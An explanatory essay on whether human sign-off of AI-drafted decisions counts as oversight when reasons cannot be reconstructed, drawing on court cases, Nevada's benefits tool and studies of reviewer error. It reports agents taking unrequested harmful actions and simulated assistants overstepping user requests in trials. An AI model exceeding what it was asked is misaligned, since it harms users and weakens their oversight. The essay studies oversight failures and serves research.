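# Does human sign-off count as oversight when the reasoning cannot be reconstructed afterwards?

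## What a sign-off is for and what it means to reconstruct a decision

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval that lets a decision or action take effect after an AI system has prepared it, wholly or in part. Officials sign benefit rulings that a program has drafted, radiologists sign reports on scans that software has already marked, and programmers approve changes that an AI system proposes to their code. Organisations usually call this step human oversight, meaning that someone checks the system so that people can catch its errors, stop its actions, answer for the results and learn from them. The approval may take a few seconds, but a court, an auditor or the person affected may ask for reasons months later, and by then the signer may be unable to say how the decision was made. People disagree about whether such an approval was oversight, and courts have begun to encounter the problem.

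### Matter of Weber

One early instance is *Matter of Weber* (2024), an inheritance dispute that the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, decided in October 2024. Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust, argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by calculating what $250,000 would have grown to in a Vanguard index fund from the end of 2004, and cross-checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. The judge, Schopf, recorded that when Ranson testified, he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it produces an answer.

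Schopf then asked Copilot about the same investment himself, on three court computers, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The first figure differed from Ranson's, and the three differed from one another by about 0.3 per cent at most. Schopf granted that the variations were small but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, called this "a bit of a parlor trick", since a chatbot does not examine its own reliability to produce such replies.

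Schopf held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before introducing AI-generated evidence. Such evidence should also go through a Frye hearing, where a New York court decides whether the relevant field generally accepts a method. Goldman saw no need for a special rule. He argued that experts already have a duty to show their work, and that one who had used a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over.

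Schopf had already found that the aunt had breached no duty, so Copilot did not decide the case. He also rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to Copilot: they started more than three years too early, ignored the $485,000 for which the trust eventually sold the property, and skipped the analysis that Ranson himself called the industry standard. The case is therefore weak evidence that forgetting a prompt will get an expert's testimony rejected, but it illustrates well what cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Although anyone with the fund's past returns could have recalculated the sum, nobody could recover what Ranson's cross-check had consisted of, or whether it had allowed for taxes and fund fees.

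The same opinion describes another gap in the record, this one unrelated to AI. The aunt had mixed holidays with trust business at the property, and the court had no travel dates, receipts or log of her work there. Schopf had doubts about her long stays, but her nephew had the burden of proof. The missing records therefore helped her, whereas the gap in Ranson's evidence hurt the side that had hired him.

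### How people come to approve AI work

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request, called a prompt. In the simplest arrangement, the model drafts or recommends something, and a person reads and approves it. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing tools and editing files as it goes, and pauses at some steps to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user must pursue a goal with the system while overseeing it. The requests for permission can come so often that people stop attending to what they approve. A signer may approve each step separately and never look at the whole. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

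Nevada's unemployment agency has chosen the drafting arrangement. When someone there appeals a decision on benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a tool run by Google will go through the evidence, check the relevant law and draft the ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then review the draft and sign off on it, which can add 10 to 30 minutes. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, so it allows one wrong draft in ten, which the referee has to catch. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some documents. The agency's director said his staff had fixed both faults. He also said these rulings could end up in court.

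In its award entry for the project, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation wrote that referees have "full authority and accountability" for every final decision. It also listed a cut of up to 75 per cent in turnaround time among the results, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's March 2026 report that live use was still some weeks away.

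### Four jobs of a sign-off

Policymakers who put a person into a decision process rarely say what the person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. For someone who later wants reasons for a decision, the four most important functions are catching errors, authorising or stopping an action, providing a person who can answer for it, and letting the organisation learn.

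An error may be a wrong fact, a sound rule that does not fit the person's circumstances, or a bias in the tool. Michigan once let an automated system accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, and that 44 per cent were still wrong where a person had reviewed the case.

Authorising is a separate matter, because a signer can hold up a bad decision by not signing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a compulsory approval a gate, since nothing happens until someone opens it. A right of veto is a switch, since the process continues unless someone interrupts it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction between systems that people can override and systems in which certain actions cannot go ahead without human judgement. Compulsory approval is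 a real safeguard, but a signer can give it without reading the file. Baum and Laux conclude that clicking "approve" on every case without genuine judgement does not make someone an overseer. They reserve that term for someone with the preparation and the position to monitor a system and intervene.

The signer may have to answer for the decision afterwards. Crootof and colleagues distinguish giving reasons, which helps people decide whether to accept a decision or how to contest it, from carrying the liability. An organisation can make someone liable who had no real influence on the outcome. They think it may be legitimate to hold the signer responsible if that person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly requires that the approver know what is uncertain and have an effective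 chance to change, limit or refuse the action. A name in a file does not show that either condition was met or record the grounds the person accepted.

The organisation can also learn from what its signers approve, correct and refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the real-time correction of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which, for example, a designer watches many cases for a decline in the system's performance and retrains it. Nevada intends to refine its tool with the referees' decisions and feedback. This works only if referees check the drafts before approving them. If they approve drafts they have hardly read, the developers will train the next version on the tool's own mistakes, marked as correct. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of loop.

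Researchers do not agree on which of these jobs belong to oversight. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and Baum and Laux also define the overseer's role as reducing risk. By either standard, a signer who spots a dangerous error and stops it has overseen the system, even if she has forgotten the episode a year later. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* ties proper authorisation to answerability, which means that others can inspect the reasons and a forum is entitled to demand an account. Two people who agree on all the facts about an unexplained approval could therefore still disagree about whether it was oversight.

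### Three routes to a later account

When someone later asks for the reasons behind a decision, the signer can try to remember them. Someone can also work the case out again from the file, perhaps by running the same AI tool a second time, or look up records made at the time, such as notes, saved prompts and system logs. None of these methods helped in Weber. Ranson had forgotten his prompt, Schopf got three different answers when he ran his own queries, and Schopf's opinion mentions no saved copy of Ranson's exchange with the tool.

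Working a case out again shows what conclusion the file leads to, but the signer may have reached that conclusion by different reasoning, or without any. Better software would not remove this limit. If Copilot had returned Ranson's figure to the cent on all three computers, the court would have learned that the figure was repeatable, but not what Ranson had asked or whether he had looked critically at the reply.

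Records can do better, depending on what they record. Reconstructing a decision means recovering both how the AI system arrived at its draft and why the signer accepted it. The first is harder. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), if the reasons for a frontier model's decision exist anywhere, they are in patterns of activity inside the model that people cannot currently interpret. American courts review government agencies by reading the record of a decision, so the article proposes a new form of record for decisions that agencies make with AI. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* doubts that an executive should have to retrace every operation of a model, which would be impractical and might explain little. It suggests that when people cannot get at the relevant reasons, an organisation may do better to make the commitment smaller or easier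 to reverse than to add paperwork.

The signer's side is easier to preserve. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which deals with decisions to release and scale up advanced AI, proposes a record that people begin before they act. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it, with the outcome added later. A benefits office could write a short version in a few lines per case. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* rejects even an audit trail that someone assembles from logs afterwards. That seems too strict, since the log entries date from the time of the events even if someone orders them later. The bigger problem is that such a trail will lack any reasons that nobody logged.

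### Reconstruction and fresh justification

Reconstructing a decision means recovering, afterwards, the reasons someone actually had for making it. A fresh justification can look the same in writing, but it gives reasons that someone works out later to support the decision, whether or not those reasons led to it.

American administrative law has long distinguished the reasons an agency gives when it acts from those it gives later. Courts judge the action on the reasons given at the time. If those are inadequate, the agency may explain its original reasoning more fully, or it may reconsider the problem and make a new decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the department's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children. Nine months after that decision,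 a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum defending it. She had not made a new decision, so she could only elaborate on her predecessor's reasons. The Court found that her reasons had little to do with her predecessor's and consisted mostly of "post hoc rationalization".

A fresh justification can establish that the outcome was right, which may be most of what a claimant or a taxpayer cares about, but it can also hide an error. For example, a referee might refuse a claim because the draft cited the wrong law, when the right law also supports refusal. A lawyer could easily defend the ruling, and the office would never find out about the wrong citation, which might appear again in the next claimant's draft and lead to a wrongful refusal. Reconstructing the referee's reasoning would have exposed the error, but this is hard even without AI, because people often misreport why they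 made a decision.

### The benefits officer

Suppose a benefits officer receives a file on a man who has left a warehouse job. An AI system has summarised his statement and his employer's, cited a rule that bars people who resign without good cause from receiving benefits, and drafted a refusal letter. The officer signs the letter. A year later, a tribunal hears the man's appeal and asks her why she refused him. Here are four versions of the officer.

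| What she did when she signed | What she can do a year later | What the tribunal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Read both statements, checked the rule, noted why his reason for leaving fell short | Finds her note and explains it | A reconstruction |
| Made the same checks, corrected a wrong date in the summary, wrote nothing down | Remembers neither the man nor the check | A signature |
| Skimmed the letter and approved it | Reads the file properly for the first time and argues well for refusal | A fresh justification |
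| Skimmed the letter and approved it | Cannot say why she refused | A signature |

The officer who checked and forgot did two of the four jobs by catching an error and knowingly authorising the refusal. She cannot answer for the refusal now, and the office could learn from her correction only if the software logged it. The officer who skimmed and argues well caught nothing, and she is giving the tribunal a misleading account of her decision, possibly in good faith. A tribunal that judged the check by the explanation would rank her above her careful colleague, and could not tell that colleague from an officer who skimmed and cannot explain her decision.

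Better records would help to separate these cases, though they would sometimes reflect badly on the signer. If a log showed that the officer approved the refusal eleven seconds after opening the file, the tribunal could reconstruct the decision fairly well and find that she refused the man because the software recommended it, without checking the recommendation.

The man might object that a check is worth nothing to him if nobody can show it happened. He has a point, because he cannot contest reasons he never receives. But his objection concerns what the officer owes him and does not settle whether she caught the error in his file. That she cannot give her reasons a year later is some evidence that she never looked. The strength of that evidence depends on how often careful signers forget their reasons and how often careless ones sound convincing, both of which psychologists can measure.

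## What reviewers catch when they sign

Signers miss errors for several reasons, most of which psychologists had described before language models existed. People with automation bias accept a machine's output without enough checking, so they miss errors the machine failed to flag or follow its recommendation against the evidence in front of them. Anchoring keeps people close to the first answer they see, whoever supplied it. For example, a referee who reads a drafted refusal before the claimant's file may find it hard to move far from refusal. Approval fatigue is the inattention caused by a stream of permission requests, and some signers have too little time per case. These causes overlap and experiments rarely separate them, but several recent experiments measured how many errors reviewers let through.

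### The Claude Code trial

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for the user's approval before every file change and every command (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts, for new sessions on its individual and team plans, with an automated check that blocks destructive or irreversible actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons and reports a trial of how well people had been doing the same job.

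Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent).

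The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but part of it might occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

One weakness of the trial is that Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The announcement gives no figure for how many safe commands the check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in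 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic still advises having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is compatible with the trial if such reviews are rare enough for people to give them real attention.

### What an approval rate can show

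Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, outside the trial, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

An approval rate doesn't show how well someone reviews requests unless we also know how many were bad. Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests and approves 970. If 30 were bad, she may have refused exactly those 30. If 200 were bad, she approved at least 170 of them. If only one was bad, she refused at least 29 harmless requests and may still have approved the bad one. The trial avoids this problem because each tester saw one command that the researchers knew to be dangerous.

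Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, against 3 per cent of single prompts. They probably read the plans more closely, though they can also reject a plan as a matter of taste. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors not to take repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may equally come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

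Even an attentive reader cannot tell from some prompts what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent approve its own actions because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show.

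People do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3 per cent of the seven. They therefore stopped about 60 per cent, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, and seven bad requests in 18 gave people reason to keep looking. The two trials measured different things, though. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have welcomed, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

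Yan also let 35 people set rules in advance for whether the assistant could take each kind of action, had to ask first or could never take it. They mostly chose "ask", and approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them. They stopped fewer actions than the people who reviewed each one, but felt no less in control.

### Adding a person to an automated check

Even if people catch so little, an organisation might keep them as a second layer, reasoning that any extra catch is worth having. The Claude Code figures can be used to estimate how much a second layer adds.

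Of 1,000 dangerous commands, people alone would stop 136 and the check alone would stop 890. Suppose that their misses were independent, so that the commands the check missed were no harder for people to spot than any others. People would then stop 13.6 per cent of the remaining 110, or about 15, and the two together would stop about 905:

1 − (0.864 × 0.11) ≈ 0.905

The trial lets us test that assumption directly, because Anthropic reports how the check and the people did on the same commands. The check missed 116 of the 1,053. If the misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught 6. At least one of them caught 943 commands, or about 896 per 1,000, and the people added only about 6 of those 896.

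The most likely explanation is that harmful commands that get past the check often look harmless to people too. The trial scored the testers and the check separately. Results could be worse when they work together, because a person who knows that software has already passed a command has a reason to look at it less carefully. But a person may also have information that the software lacks, such as that a folder holds the only copy of someone's work. Reviewers with such information would catch more of the errors that the check misses, and the combined figure could exceed 905.

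### Seeing the machine's answer first

Approving a command takes a second or two of attention, whereas a benefits referee or a radiologist has to form a judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how an AI system's answer affects such judgements, using puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

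In their first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have reached the tempting answer unaided. A better measure is the fall in accuracy of about 14 percentage points, compared with people without the chatbot, when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

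Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person uses an aid such as a calculator to reduce mental work but keeps reasoning. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they treat as a set of specific errors. The experiments do not really test these distinctions, because participants' accuracy would have risen and fallen in the same way if they had read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible.

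Their other two experiments changed the conditions. In the second, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. The limit did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice, which was nearly three-quarters of the time either way. More time may therefore improve reviewers' own reasoning without making them more sceptical of the machine.

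In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others. This is the most encouraging result of the three, but even these participants solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot. Few signers get this kind of feedback; a benefits officer, for example, may learn of a mistake months later, if someone appeals.

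Sometimes a reviewer should admit that they cannot judge a draft and pass the case to someone else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it.

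The last experiment is the closest to signing a draft, because the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. When nothing was at stake, seeing that answer cut the share of questions people declined from 35 to 1 per cent, and the share they answered correctly from 27 to 7 per cent. Since people attempted more questions but got fewer right, some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Anchoring would have this effect, but so would trust in the machine. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people who could consult it.

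Financial incentives helped a little. When participants in the last experiment gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 7 per cent of the time, still far below the 39 per cent rate among those who did not. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this with older research in which people who had to account for their accuracy relied less on automated aids. If that holds for sign-offs, expecting to give reasons later could improve the check itself, even if nobody ever asks for them.

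The AI in these experiments is nearly always wrong, which would be unusual for a tool in everyday use. With a good tool, fewer people saying "I don't know" might mean that more of them had the right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether usually correct advice would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. But wrong drafts matter most for oversight, because the reviewer is there to catch them.

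### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI systems show a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or a summary of that text. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that seeing these steps may encourage people to defer to the system, although a reviewer might be expected to find more errors with the steps in view. In their account, text that resembles human thinking makes the system seem able to reason, and people who also believe it is cleverer than they are will let it judge for them. They present a conceptual argument without an experiment, and they state that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

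Experiments give the idea only partial support. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
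|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than those who did not, and almost exactly as many wrong ones, so the figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, a small difference in groups of this size. More worryingly, people who found a trace helpful judged 86.7 per cent of the answers correct, but only 55.8 per cent of their judgements were right. People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, so this approach is worth testing on more people.

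What a reviewer notices also depends on the type of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0 per cent said yes, but when it left out an important step, only 39.4 per cent did. The second figure overstates how many noticed the omission, because 15.5 per cent also reported an error in sound reasoning. People spotted fewer errors when the text sounded confident, although they did not report trusting it more. Omissions are a serious problem for anyone signing a summary or a draft. Nevada's tool missed some documents in its early tests, and a referee who read only the draft would have had little chance of noticing.

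The layout of the reasoning also affects how well reviewers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of 50 people, Lim, Shin and Hong found that participants preferred reasoning that the model had organised into plans or smaller problems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. An organisation that chose a review screen by asking its staff which one they liked could end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

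### The Cigna denials

In all of these experiments, people had at least some chance to read what they were judging. But in 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected patients' claims in bulk, spending an average of about 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", picked out the claims for denial by comparing the treatment on each bill with the patient's diagnosis. PxDx may be much simpler than a language model, but the doctors' approval had the same function as any other sign-off.

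Cigna replied that the software checked the billing codes for common, low-cost procedures so that it could pay doctors sooner. It added that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. But a denied claim can still harm patients, who may have to pay the bill themselves. Cigna's first point suggests a better defence. If doctors had carefully examined the rule that matched treatments to diagnoses, they might not have needed to study each claim. That would be oversight of the system, and it could work well for simple rules. However, it would miss patients whose circumstances did not fit the rule, and a doctor's signature on an individual denial implies that someone considered that patient.

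Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that it rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead. He found that no plaintiff had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denial of benefits, but he allowed them to amend their complaint (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

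The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides had agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly with a similar case in Connecticut.

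## Transactive memory: how people share out what they remember

Even a careful signer will forget most of the cases she approves. Long before AI, organisations coped with this by dividing up what people had to remember. An accountant keeps track of the tax rules, a long-serving clerk remembers how the office handled a similar case, and everyone else only needs to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. If an AI system can take part in it, a signer who has forgotten a decision might still be able to answer for it by asking the system.

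### Wegner's theory

Wegner introduced the idea in a 1985 book chapter about couples, written with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel. A transactive memory system consists of what each member remembers and what each knows about the others' memories. Someone who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does. "You just have to remember who knows it," Wegner said in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*.

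In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (1995), Wegner compared such groups to linked computers and described three processes they depend on. One of these, directory updating, is learning who knows what. Strangers begin with stereotypes about age and sex, which people who know each other better can do without. One partner may agree to pay the bills and so become the source for anything about money. People also infer knowledge from what someone enjoys, or from who heard a piece of news first or most recently. Beliefs about who knows what can be wrong, and *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (2004) treats their accuracy as one of the main ways such systems differ.

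Information allocation means passing new information to the group member responsible for that subject, so that the others don't need to remember it. It fails when everyone expects someone else to remember an item and nobody does. A benefits officer could make this mistake with software if she assumes it saves the reasons for each refusal when it saves only the refusal letter.

Retrieval coordination means using the directory to find information the group already holds. A member who needs a fact asks the person most likely to know it, or asks a colleague who that is. A wrong answer or no answer is also useful, because the member can then correct the directory.

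Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the theory on 59 dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the rest with strangers of the opposite sex. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, expecting to be tested together on the word or phrase underlined in each. The researchers then tested everyone alone and credited a pair with any item that either member recalled.

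| Average items recalled per pair | Couples | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about who should remember what | 31.4 | 27.6 |
| Researchers assigned subjects to each person | 23.8 | 30.1 |

The couples' advantage in the first row is weak evidence, because it passed a one-sided statistical test but would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided one. Their poor result in the second row is more convincing. The researchers suggest that the assigned division of labour disrupted the one couples already had. In support of this, couples agreed about which of them was the expert on 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance.

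Everyone took the test alone, so the experiment measured how pairs divide up learning, but not how one partner retrieves information through the other. A signer who has to account for a decision depends on that kind of retrieval.

### Measuring transactive memory in teams

Most research on transactive memory in work teams uses a questionnaire. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed 15 statements for team members to rate, and tested them on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. The statements cover specialisation, credibility and coordination, which Hewitt and Roberts (2015), in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, define as the extent to which members hold unique knowledge, find one another's knowledge credible, and can work together to reach it.

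The three scores are signs that a transactive memory system exists, and Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, warn against interpreting any of them alone. A team may coordinate well simply because it follows a schedule or a chain of command. A benefits office that approves its software's drafts on time could get a high score for coordination even if nobody could later find out why it had refused a claim.

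The credibility score is also awkward to apply to oversight. In Hewitt and Roberts' version, which they tested on 397 people in relationships, wanting to double-check a partner's information lowers the score. That is reasonable for couples, but a signer is supposed to double-check. A signer who gives her AI system full marks may have good grounds for trusting it or automation bias, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish the two.

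Subject to those limits, the research supports the idea that sharing out knowledge helps. In an early experiment that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups that had trained together to assemble electronics remembered the procedure better and performed better than groups whose members had trained separately. Later studies in laboratories and workplaces have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. Lewis and Herndon expect it to help most when members share a goal, the work divides into parts and the answer is demonstrably right or wrong. In many disputed decisions about benefits, the answer cannot be shown to be right or wrong.

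### When a signer need not know the details

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls during an operation, and the family later asks why the anaesthetist chose a particular drug. The lead surgeon may not know, but she can ask the anaesthetist to explain, and nobody would conclude that she had supervised the operation badly. If she tried to follow every decision about the anaesthetic, she would have less attention for her own work. Researchers have studied transactive memory in anaesthesia teams, among other groups.

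The surgeon's ignorance is acceptable only because the hospital can still get an explanation from someone. That requires the anaesthetist to be available for questions and follow-ups, to remember the case or have notes she can interpret, and to recognise when she does not know. If she has died and her notes contain only the word "stable", the family will get no explanation, however well the team worked on the day.

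The surgeon also cannot delegate everything. She has to explain her own decisions, such as the decision to operate, and a colleague can do this for her only if she told them her reasons. Similarly, the benefits officer could reasonably let an AI system store what the employer's statement said, but the system has no record of her reasons for accepting the draft unless she entered them.

### An AI assistant as a memory partner

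Lewis and Herndon reviewed studies of databases and staff directories, and found that these older tools can help people learn who knows what but do not reliably improve performance. They thought this was because the tools lacked the exchanges in which people teach one another, correct mistakes and combine what they know. A modern AI assistant can do much more of this, since it answers questions in ordinary language and responds to objections.

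A language model's memory, however, works differently from a colleague's. The model normally learns nothing permanent from a conversation. It produces each reply from its training and the text it receives at that moment, which usually includes the conversation so far. A new conversation starts without the earlier text, but some products save notes or past conversations and add the relevant parts to what the model receives.

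| What the signer needs a year later | Assistant without stored memory | Assistant with stored memory | New model that receives the old notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is still there | Only if the developer still offers the model | Only if the developer still offers the model | No, a different model answers |
| It remembers the case | No | As far as the saved text goes | As far as the saved text goes |
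| It recognises what it does not know | Unreliably | Unreliably, though it can check the notes | Unreliably, and it may describe the old model's work as its own |
| People can question it | Yes, about any file they supply | Yes, about the file and the notes | Yes, about the file and the notes |

An assistant does best on the last condition, since it will answer any number of questions at any hour. Questioning a partner is of little use, however, if it has no memory of the case. In the Weber case, the judge could question Copilot as much as he liked, but its replies did not show what the expert witness had asked it.

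Stored memory helps considerably, because an assistant that has saved a whole conversation can quote it word for word, which few colleagues could do a year later. But when someone asks why it recommended refusal, the assistant reads the saved text much as a newcomer would. It can report the reasons if the text contains them, but otherwise it can only offer a new justification.

A user also has to do considerable work to keep the stored material usable. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) analysed the record of a real project in which a founder without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant over five sessions and 843 turns. Çögenli did the analysis separately with Claude and with ChatGPT, asking both how users keep such work going when the system's memory is limited. Both analyses moved from whether the system could recall earlier work to whether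 the user could still use that work. The analysis with Claude focused on the work of keeping the collaboration usable, while the one with ChatGPT focused on how the state of the project was spread across different materials.

One researcher studied one project using the kind of system under study, so the work cannot show how common these difficulties are, but two details are relevant to sign-offs. Çögenli had to exclude a third system, Gemini, after failing to establish that it had processed the full record, so giving an assistant a file does not guarantee that it has used all of it. Çögenli also found that continuing a conversation did not mean accepting what the AI had proposed. A saved conversation may therefore show what a signer read but not what she agreed with.

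The anaesthetist would know if she had not been in the operating theatre. An assistant that has no record of a case may say so or may produce plausible reasons from the file, and users are poor at telling when to believe it. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated how often models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. Wording that expressed the model's own confidence narrowed the gap. The study used older models, but the effect of length came from the readers, so better models would not necessarily remove it.

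Replacing the model creates a further problem, also seen in human groups. Lewis and Herndon describe an experiment in which groups developed a transactive memory system and then had one member replaced. The groups tended to keep using their old division of knowledge, and did worse at an assembly task as a result. When the researchers coached these groups to reflect on what the group now knew, they did better than groups whose membership had not changed.

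People usually notice when a colleague leaves. But a software company can replace a model without changing the product's name or screen, so users may keep relying on strengths the new model lacks, or checking for faults it doesn't have. Pausing to test the new model might help them, as a pause helped the groups in the experiment, though that experiment involved only people.

There is still little research on whole teams that include AI. Bienefeld and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses who worked with an AI system in a simulated ward. Teams that got more information from the AI also came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more, but only if they were among the higher-performing teams. Getting information from human colleagues went with less of both. The study was observational, so good teams may simply have used the AI better. It also did not test whether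 anyone could explain the treatment months later.

### The Google effect

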